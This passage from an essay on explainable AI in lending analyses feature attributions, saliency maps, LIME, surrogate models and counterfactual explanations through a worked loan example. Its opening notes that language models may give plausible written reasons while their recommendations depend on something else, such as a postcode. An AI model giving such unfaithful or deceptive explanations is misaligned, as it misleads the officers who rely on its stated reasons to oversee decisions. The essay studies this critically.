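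But the answers must also be accurate, and the model could give the same ones even if its recommendation depended on a postcode. Zerilli thought it safe to assume good faith because he was discussing classifiers, which he considered too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. It would be rash to assume the same of language models. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, however, concludes too quickly that a model's written reasons have nothing to do with its decision. If the model writes out its considerations before answering, they may influence the answer, and experiments can test whether they do.

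Some philosophers think that giving a reason takes more than accuracy. Robert Brandom thinks it means taking on a commitment, which the speaker has to repair or withdraw if it conflicts with something else she has said. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies this standard to an answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools for people who exchange reasons, and that the models are not yet clearly participants in that exchange. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff goes further and argues that neither current AI systems nor those of the foreseeable future have moral reasons, because they do not share the human "form of life".

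A lender's model might recommend refusing an applicant on Monday because of her short job history, then on Tuesday recommend approving someone with a shorter one and no better prospects. If the loan officer points this out, the model may apologise and correct itself. But unless someone stores the correction, it may not affect Wednesday's applications, whereas a colleague who behaved this way would soon have to explain himself.

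The officer can still treat the model's explanation, "high debt and a short job history", as a suggestion, check it against the application, and refuse the loan for that reason if she finds it convincing. It would then be her reason, whether or not it was the model's. But if she signs because the model recommended a refusal, and reads the explanation only for reassurance, the refusal is still based on whatever produced the recommendation, which may have been the applicant's postcode.

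## Feature attributions

A loan officer who cannot adopt a model's reasons can still find out which facts its output depended on and judge those facts herself. She is most likely to have a feature attribution for this, which for the applicant with all three facts is a list of three numbers, one for each fact. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate these numbers. Most either compare the applicant with other people or measure how the output responds to changes in the application. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the outputs for cases similar to the applicant's.

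### Dividing the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this formula to explain models. Its method, SHAP, treats a model's inputs as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

To apply it to F, we count "refuse" as 1 and "approve" as 0, and compare the applicant with a baseline. A natural baseline is someone with none of the three facts, whom F approves. We then give this person the applicant's facts one at a time, and credit each fact with any change in the output when we add it. The result depends on the order, so we repeat this for all six orders and average each fact's credit.

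If the postcode is added first, it changes the approval to a refusal and gets all the credit. The same happens if it is added second, because neither a short job history nor high debt is enough on its own for F to refuse. If it is added last, the other two facts have already produced a refusal, and the later of them gets the credit. The postcode therefore gets the credit in four of the six orders, for an attribution of 2/3, and the job history and the debt each get it in one, for an attribution of 1/6.

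The general formula, for a model with n inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the credit for input i, S is a set of other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The sum runs over every possible S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The loan example has eight sets of inputs to evaluate, but an application with 23 features has more than eight million, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

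Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value formula has three properties. The numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its baseline output. A missing input must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its credit must not fall. These are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but none of them requires the numbers to show what would happen if one of the facts were different.

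### One attribution, three models

Suppose the lender had used another model, G, which scores each applicant as A/6 + B/6 + 2C/3 and refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The applicant with all three facts scores 1, so G refuses her too. Because the score is a plain sum, the Shapley formula credits each fact with its own term, giving 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same numbers that F produced.

Suppose she moves to a postcode that is not on the list. Under F she still doesn't get the loan, because of her job history and debt. Under G her score falls to 1/3 and she gets it. An officer who had only the attribution could not have known whether the move would change the decision.

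Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the standard practice is to calculate SHAP values from the score, even when a threshold turns the score into a decision. The comparison here therefore uses G's score, though it may seem unfair to compare that with F's decision. If a lender instead calculated the values from G's decisions, the postcode would receive all the attribution, because G in effect refuses everyone with a listed postcode and nobody else. The officer could then tell G from F.

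But this would not help her with a third model, H, which outputs only decisions, not scores. H refuses people who have a listed postcode and either a short job history or high debt. The postcode gets the credit in every order except the two in which it is added first, so the attribution is again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

| Model | Attribution (A, B, C) | All three facts | Without the postcode | Postcode only | Enough for a refusal |
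|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | The postcode; or the job history and debt |
| G | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | refuse | approve | refuse | The postcode |
| H | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | refuse | approve | approve | The postcode with either of the others |

The differences in the last column matter to an officer who would never accept a postcode as a reason. If the model is F, she can still refuse the loan on grounds she accepts, but if it is G or H, every ground for the model's refusal includes the applicant's postcode.

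### Whom the applicant is compared with

The numbers also change with the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone whom F approved despite a short job history. The job history gets zero, since both people have a short one, and the debt and the postcode get 1/2 each. If the lender compares her with someone from a listed postcode, whom F would also refuse, all three facts get zero. If it uses the average of the eight possible applicants, the job history and the debt get 1/12 each and the postcode gets 5/24. These add up to 3/8, the difference between her output of 1 and the average output of 5/8, since F refuses five of the eight.

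In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups. When they compared a person with her own group instead of with everyone, nearly all the credit moved from one feature to the other. They mainly worry that a bank will pick the comparison that suits it when it explains a refusal to a customer. A loan officer has less to fear because she and the lender mostly want the same thing, but a lender that wants her to sign off quickly may also prefer a reassuring comparison.

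None of these comparisons is wrong. "Why did we refuse her when we approved him?" is an ordinary question, and its answer depends on who he is. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them. Stating them would prevent some mistakes, but it would not distinguish F from H, which give the same numbers with the same baseline.

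When inputs are correlated, attributions also depend on how the method defines the model's output for a partly known applicant. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average over people who share the known facts. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have both high debt and a listed postcode, the other half have neither, and the model refuses people because of their postcode alone. Learning that a refused applicant has high debt then changes the average output as much as learning her postcode does, so each input gets an attribution of 1/4. The officer would see high debt on the list, think it a respectable reason, and not know that the model had ignored it.

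The usual alternative is to vary each input independently. The debt then gets zero and the postcode 1/2, which describes the model better. But to calculate this, the software has to run the model on people with high debt and an unlisted postcode, and the lender has no such applicants. Bordt and colleagues point out that a model's owner can change its behaviour on such cases, and so change the explanations, without changing the decision for any real person.

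### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as an input changes slightly. F has no gradient because it accepts only yes or no, but the formula c + ab − abc gives the same answers as F for all eight applicants and also accepts values in between. When a, b and c all equal 1, the formula's gradient is zero for every input. This is correct, since changing any one fact about this applicant would not change the decision, but an officer who read three zeros would probably conclude that the model had refused the applicant for no reason.

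*Integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the zeros by starting at a baseline and moving in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the line. When the baseline has none of the three facts, all three inputs equal t at each point. The gradients for the job history and the debt are both t(1 − t), which integrates to 1/6. The gradient for the postcode is 1 − t², which integrates to 2/3.

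These are the Shapley values again. Integrated gradients also gives the same numbers for G and for the corresponding smooth version of H, c(a + b − ab). Two of the best-known methods therefore agree about this applicant, but neither distinguishes the three models. The plain gradient does, although it looked unhelpful earlier. It is (0, 0, 0) for F, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) for G and (0, 0, 1) for H.

For a photograph or an X-ray, each pixel is an input, and software displays the attributions as a heat map called a saliency map. People find these maps easy to believe. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) mentions the worry that a map can look coherent because it traces the edges of objects, but be unrelated to the model's decision.

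In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and compared the maps from before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the parameters or the training data.

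Later work made the result less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the parameters are randomised, but that every attribution method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. The test can still catch a bad method, but passing it establishes little, because a map can depend on the model without showing how the model used what the map highlights.

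Other evidence against saliency maps is harder to interpret. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. This matters to a doctor who wants help finding a lesion, but it does not show that the maps misdescribed the models, because a model may really have relied on the wrong part of the image.

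### What an attribution cannot rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the difficulty is general, not specific to F, G and H. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the numbers add up to the difference from the baseline. (They call this completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness test for an explanation.) Second, when a model just sums the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit for its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

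If a lender scores people on income alone, the attribution to income must equal the entire difference between an applicant's score and the baseline's. It is the same whether a small pay rise would improve her score, worsen it or leave it unchanged, so she can't tell from it which would happen.

When the model has many inputs, the proof works by changing the model far away from the applicant. For any two ways the output might respond to her income, such as rising and falling, there are two models that each respond in one of those ways near her but behave differently elsewhere, so that both give the same attribution. Someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which model it came from. Formally, any test based on the attribution has a specificity no greater than 1 minus its sensitivity.

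The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is fairly rich, as it is for typical neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist for every attribution, but a lender's model may not be one of them.

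Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but failed too often to be reliable. On images, no method did noticeably better than chance.

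Günther and colleagues set a weaker standard. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone had left open. What it rules out depends on what the user already knows about the model. If she knows only that it is a decision tree, a series of questions about the applicant of any length, then SHAP values are uninformative. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can keep those fixed and still give any outputs for a finite sample of other people. Gradients are uninformative if she knows only that the model is a differentiable function, because a gradient can change completely within a tiny distance.

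Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so an officer who read fifty a day for years still could not rule anything out with certainty. She might reach probable conclusions, a possibility they leave for future research.

Their positive results show that SHAP values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and that gradients do if she knows a limit on how quickly they can change. But the limit can be very loose. A tree with a depth of 30 may have more than a billion endpoints, and the theorem does not guarantee that an attribution reveals much about it.

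Even an informative explanation is not always enough, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. The loan example has only eight possible applicants, so the attribution rules out most of the candidate rules. Of the 64 yes/no rules that refuse the applicant with all three facts and approve the one with none, only six give 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the officer also knew that none of the facts could ever help an applicant, only F and H would remain. Whether she could refuse this loan for a reason she accepts depends on which of the two is the actual rule.

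### When methods disagree

Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction by one model and got four different sets of feature attributions. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE attributed the most to the ninth. The researchers conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for its decision, even for an expert who can inspect it.

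They are right that nothing in F determines whether the postcode deserves 2/3 or 1/2 of the credit. But F does determine which facts were enough for the refusal, and the officer needs to know those facts much more than the shares of credit. A decision can have several sufficient grounds, and so no unique reason, without those grounds being a matter of opinion.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found more disagreement on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on data about criminal defendants,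 which has seven. They then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey reply that the methods often calculate different quantities, so it is usually a mistake to ask which one is correct. This is a good answer to the charge that the methods contradict each other, but the officer still has to know which quantity she wants, and she may want one that none of them calculates.

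Other researchers have tried to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its explanations are consistent with one another. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement partly to interactions between inputs, such as job history and debt in F, and divides applicants into regions where these effects are small. If F's applicants were divided by postcode, F would refuse everyone in the listed areas. Every method would then agree that this applicant's debt and job history contributed nothing within her region, and the explanation would no longer show the officer the reason that the officer accepts. Agreement is useful, but SHAP and integrated gradients already agree about F, G and H.

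Attributions from the same method can also change after a model's retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every input. In one of their examples, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. SHAP may rank income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. The researchers found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

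They do not blame SHAP, which calculates the right values for each model, and they recommend averaging those values over 25 or more models. The average is useful for studying what generally predicts default, but it is the wrong explanation to give the officer, because the refusal came from only one of those models and the average may not describe that model.

### A reason to look again

An exact Shapley value passes the test of accuracy as a statement about an average over the orders in which features are added. It fails if the officer takes it as a statement about what would change the outcome, which is how most people would read "the postcode contributed 2/3". Removing the postcode, the largest contributor, does not change F's refusal.

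An attribution may list all the relevant facts, but it fails the test of completeness because it does not show which of them were enough, alone or together, for the decision. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* about "vague importance metrics", which leave out how a model uses its variables. Without this information, the officer can judge whether a postcode should count at all, but not whether an attribution of 2/3 is too much. A map of pixels gives her even less to judge. Timing is the easiest test to pass, since the lender can calculate an attribution as soon as the model returns its output and show it to her before she signs.

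Attributions are better at exposing a forbidden input. If each fact can only count against an applicant, and the baseline is someone with none of these facts, then every fact that belongs to a barely sufficient set gets some credit. An exact calculation of this kind will therefore reveal F's use of the postcode. The guarantee fails when the same fact can count for or against an applicant. Suppose a model refuses people who have both a short job history and high debt, and also people who have neither. For an applicant with both, each fact gets zero credit, even though removing either one would get her the loan.

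Even disagreement between methods can be useful. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool that its developers tried on German credit data, treats disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more closely before acting on a prediction. An officer who sees a postcode on the list, or on one method's list but not another's, has a good question to ask about the file.

Trying other inputs is usually the best way to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this in place of attributions, and show that about 20,000 trials are enough to test reliably whether a model is sensitive to ten features, if its output changes only gradually. But an attribution is still useful to an officer with 23 features to consider and only a few minutes, because it gives her a reason to start with the postcode. Bordt and colleagues think that anyone who can query a model no longer needs its explanations, which is too strong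 in her case. If she resubmits the application without the postcode, and then again with the postcode as the only adverse fact, F refuses both times, G refuses only the second time, and H refuses neither time.

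## Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

An officer who changes one fact in an application and resubmits it learns how the model treats one other case. Researchers do this on a larger scale. They can run the model on thousands of cases and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to its answers. They can also search for a case that closely resembles the applicant's but gets a different answer, and report the difference as a counterfactual explanation.

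### Imitating the whole model

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the opaque model on a set of applications and records its outputs, then trains a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules to predict them. Whether the applicants repaid their loans doesn't matter at this stage. As Babic and Cohen (2023) explain in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the surrogate is a second function built to match the first rather than the world. The analyst measures its success by its fidelity, which is how often its outputs match the model's.

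Suppose G, a surrogate for F, in effect refuses everyone with a listed postcode and nobody else. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 have a short job history and high debt but live elsewhere. F refuses those 50 and G approves them, while the two models agree about the other 950, so G's fidelity is 95%. G is wrong about all 50, who are the only people F refuses purely for reasons the officer accepts, so the 5% error rate is not each applicant's chance of a wrong explanation.

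Software could at least flag those 50, because G's result would contradict the output on the officer's screen. It would not flag the applicant with all three facts, because both models refuse her and she counts among the 950 successes. But G leaves out her job history and debt, which were also enough for F to refuse her.

Rudin discusses a linear surrogate model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. The surrogate depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two factors. A linear model can't fit a nonlinear relationship exactly, and a correlated variable such as race may account for some of the error. Surrogates can also hide a real bias. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in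 medical AI* cites research by Balagopalan and colleagues that found biases in post-hoc explanations themselves, which may make a model's biases harder to detect.

### Imitating the model near one case

A surrogate has an easier task if it only has to match the model for cases like the applicant's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* for this purpose. It works as follows:

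1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. Create variations by removing some of the components at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each variation and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few terms to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

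The fitted model is the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the opaque model, g is a candidate surrogate, x is the original case and z is a variation on it. z′ represents z as a list of components marked present or absent. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of components, so the penalty is zero up to that maximum and infinite beyond it.

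In the loan example there are only eight variations, so the software can use them all. If they all have equal weight, the best fit to F is

0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C

F refuses all four applicants in the table who live in a listed postcode and one of the four who don't, so the coefficient for postcode is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The same calculation for the job history or the debt gives 3/4 − 1/2, or 0.25. If a score of 0.5 or more means "refuse", this formula matches F for all eight applicants.

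That success depends on how many facts the explanation can include and how the variations are weighted. If the officer asks for an explanation with only one fact, the best fit becomes 0.25 + 0.75C, which refuses the same people as G. Shortening a perfect surrogate has removed the reason the officer accepts. If each changed fact instead cuts a variation's weight to a quarter, the full fit becomes 0.384 + 0.16A + 0.16B + 0.36C, and a person whose only adverse fact is high debt scores 0.544, although F would approve her. She differs from the original applicant in two respects, so her case had little influence on the fit. LIME is working as intended here, but an officer who sees only the coefficients can't tell how far from the applicant they stop being reliable.

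Real applications have too many variations to try them all, so the explanation also depends on which ones the software samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fit. According to Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), two nearly identical inputs can receive very different post-hoc explanations even when the prediction is the same. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why. They also acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the software can estimate how good the fit is and show users the estimate.

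LIME can still reveal a serious flaw in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation consisted largely of words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person can see that the model should not rely on such words without having an exact account of how it works.

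Babic and Cohen call explanations of this kind "insincere-by-design", partly because different people get different ones. They compare LIME to someone who rejects a man for being under six feet tall and a month later is seriously dating a man who is 5′8″. The comparison is fair when an explanation implies a general rule that the model does not follow. But giving people different explanations is not insincere in itself, since F refuses some people for their postcode and others for their debts and job history.

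### Points and rules

The formula 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C adds up points, whereas F applies a rule, but both refuse the same applicants. Under each, the postcode is enough for a refusal, and so are the other two facts together. An applicant whose only problem is high debt gets the loan under both, even though the formula gives her 0.25 points for it. If the officer sees only decisions, no difference in the grounds for refusal remains, and she could make a refusal by F her own after reading the formula.

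The difference would matter if the lender also used the score, for example to set interest rates. A successful applicant with high debt would then pay more under the formula than one without high debt, but F provides no basis for charging her more.

Perfect fidelity can also be misleading when it is measured only on past applications. Suppose everyone who has applied from a listed postcode rents their home, and no other applicant does. A surrogate that replaced the postcode with renting would agree with F about every past applicant but disagree about a homeowner in a listed postcode. An officer who saw no harm in counting renting against people would be endorsing a reason that F never used.

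### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin claims that explanations must be wrong. If a surrogate matches the model completely, the lender could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about some cases. Rudin would prefer to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

The first possibility would help the loan officer, because a lender that found the points formula could use it in place of F, make the same decisions and give her a model she can read. The second is a bigger problem for explaining the whole model than for explaining a single refusal. Rudin herself describes readable models that are too long to take in but still give short, exact explanations of single cases. A lender might have hundreds of conditions, each sufficient for refusal, and show a client only one that she meets. That may satisfy the client, but it would not be enough for the officer, because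 the lender could show her the job history and debt and leave out the postcode.

Some philosophers argue that an explanation need not be strictly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that science has not traditionally required strict truth. The ideal gas law distorts how gases behave, yet scientists accept and even welcome the distortion. *Idealization and Explainable AI* defends LIME in this way, arguing that its linear models leave out causally unimportant features and highlight the patterns that matter to the output.

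A simplification that is harmless for one purpose can, however, be unacceptable for another. *SIDEs* gives the example of a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped this assumption because it made farms appear responsible for too much of the pollution. An analyst could safely use G to estimate how many people F will refuse, but an officer could not use it to decide whether she agrees with a refusal, because G omits one of the two grounds she has to judge.

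*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also compares surrogates to scientific models but draws a more cautious conclusion. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, and engineers know that satellite navigation needs general relativity as well. Someone who receives a surrogate without knowing where it fails may be worse off than someone with no explanation. Oh's *Position* defends approximate explanations as long as researchers test them and state their limits. Its concern is scientific discovery, where an imperfect account of a model may suggest a hypothesis about a disease that an experiment can then confirm. The officer, however, is asking why the model refused this applicant, and an explanation could be wrong about that even if it led her to a true belief about who repays loans.

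### Using a readable model instead

Rudin's solution is to use a readable model from the start. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, but three rules predicted rearrest about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A simpler model also reduces data-entry mistakes. If 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys are wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error.

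Rudin argues that such simple models do so well because a limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Reading a model can also help people improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its source.

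Other researchers are less confident that the drawbacks of readable models are so small. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that finding a good one for a particular problem takes time, effort and possibly expert knowledge. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reviews two later tests of Rudin's claim, with mixed results. In one, users regarded a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable, and it predicted well. The other, in two areas of public policy, found that readable models were not necessarily more explainable than opaque ones. But people may regard a model as explainable because its explanations are clear, even if those explanations are not faithful to the model.

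Babic and Cohen accept that a readable model is sometimes less accurate. They imagine a law school that uses grades and admission test scores to predict which of 150 students are admissible. A linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. If the school explains the network with a linear approximation, a candidate with a test score of 175 may conclude that she needs a grade average of about 3.0 when she needs 3.4. Babic and Cohen would rather the school openly chose between accuracy and readability than tried to have both.

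Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 and 2019 and mostly concern tables of data. Leonelli argues that large language models have since removed the choice in many fields, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. A decision tree can't read letters or hold a conversation, but the system that does these things need not also make the decision. Leonelli proposes that a language model should extract the facts from a document and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which experts can inspect and correct. A lender could similarly use a language model to find an applicant's debts in her bank statements, and then apply a readable rule. The loan officer would need to check the debts against the statements, because Leonelli considers the translation from text into variables the most uncertain part of the design.

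For ordinary loan applications, a lender can often give the loan officer a model whose reasons for a decision she can read, with little or no loss of accuracy. Rudin reports that on the FICO competition's data, readable models performed no differently from opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Lenders who keep an opaque model need another way to show the officer why it rejected an application.

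### The smallest change that would have helped

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell someone who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. To find such a statement, software looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

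x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version of it, y′ is the output she wanted and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises an altered application that does not get the desired output, and the second penalises large alterations. The software repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

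d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a £5,000 change in income count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one student needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 and do slightly better in the exam. With the distance given above, the same student needed only to raise the exam score from 18.3 to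 34.9.

No single change would get the loan applicant with all three facts accepted. One correct explanation is that she would have been accepted with a longer job history and another address. That is true under F, but also under a rule that refuses anyone with at least two of the three facts, and under a rule that ignores debt and refuses anyone with either a short job history or a listed postcode. The postcode alone is enough for a refusal under F and the rule that ignores debt, but not under the two-out-of-three rule. An officer who had only this explanation could not tell which of the three rules the lender was using.

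Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help decision subjects understand, contest or change a result without having to learn how the model works. They say that counterfactuals "describe only some of the dependencies". In their experiment, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, while those for white students did not. They warn that a counterfactual that does not change someone's race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

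### Assumptions behind the choice

The problem is worse with model H, which refuses people who have a listed postcode and either a short job history or high debt. Suppose an applicant has a listed postcode and a short job history, but not high debt. She would have got the loan with a longer job history or at another address. Software that prefers the easier change may report only the job history. The officer would then see a respectable reason, even though H refuses only people with a listed postcode. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that because counterfactuals favour what is easiest to change, they may conceal that a decision largely depended on something a person can't change, such as race.

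Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. The first is that each change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, but this would reset her length of employment, which might lead to another refusal.

The second is that the data show how to compare different features. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could then explain the same refusal differently, and neither comparison reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant.

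People also assume they can consider the loan in isolation, but someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in her old one to improve her chances of getting the loan.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same until the applicant returns, responds in a consistent direction to each feature, and outputs only yes or no. But a model might score people who have been in a job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed for five or more. Lenders also retrain their models and offer loans at different interest rates, so a change that would get an applicant a loan at a high rate might not get her one at a low rate.

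Barocas and colleagues are mainly worried about the applicant, and some of these problems matter less to the officer. She isn't making career plans based on the explanation, and she needs to understand only the model that produced today's output. But the comparison between features affects her, because it determines which of several true counterfactuals she sees. Inconsistent responses can also mislead her. If she reads that two more years in the job would have helped, she may think the model rewards experience, even though it would have rejected the applicant again with a further year or two. Whoever controls an explanation of any kind can also make it misleading.

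### Surrogates and counterfactuals on the four tests

| Explanation | Accurate | Complete | Assessable | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | Only where it matches the model's grounds | Not reliably | Yes, if it is short | Yes |
| LIME's coefficients | Roughly, near the case | No | Partly | Yes |
| One counterfactual | Yes | No | Yes | If the officer sees it before signing |
| Every smallest counterfactual | Yes | Yes | If the list is short | If there is time to compute it |

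A counterfactual passes the accuracy test because the software has run the model on the altered application. A surrogate's prediction about that application is only an estimate until someone runs the model on it. LIME's coefficients can be only partly assessed, for the same reason as other attributions.

The officer can work out all the grounds for the refusal from a full list of counterfactuals, but not from just one. Under F, two smallest changes would get the loan for the applicant with all three facts: a longer job history with a different address, or lower debt with a different address. The grounds for the refusal are the smallest sets of facts that include at least one fact from each change. The postcode appears in both changes, so it was enough by itself for a refusal. The job history appears in one and the debt in the other, so together they were also enough. Under the two-out-of-three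 rule, there would be a third change, a longer job history with lower debt, and no single fact would appear in all three, so none would be enough by itself.

This post-hoc explanation gives the officer everything she needs, so the premise that such explanations never supply a faithful reconstruction is false for models as simple as F, and for some larger ones. An application with 23 yes/no facts has about 8.4 million possible versions. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations. At that rate, a lender could run the model on every version of the application in less than an hour and a half, and would have to repeat this only when the model changed. The list for one applicant might still be too long to read. If the inputs are exact incomes, X-rays or letters, there are far too many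 versions to try, and the officer has to rely on a search that may miss the change that would have revealed the postcode's role.

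## Models' written accounts and their internal workings

When a loan application consists of letters and bank statements, nobody can run every possible version of it through the model. But if the model is a language model, the loan officer can ask it to explain its recommendation. Many recent models are reasoning models, which generate a long text called a chain of thought before they answer. The officer might therefore have three texts about one applicant: the chain of thought, the reasons given with the recommendation, and the model's reply if she later asks why.

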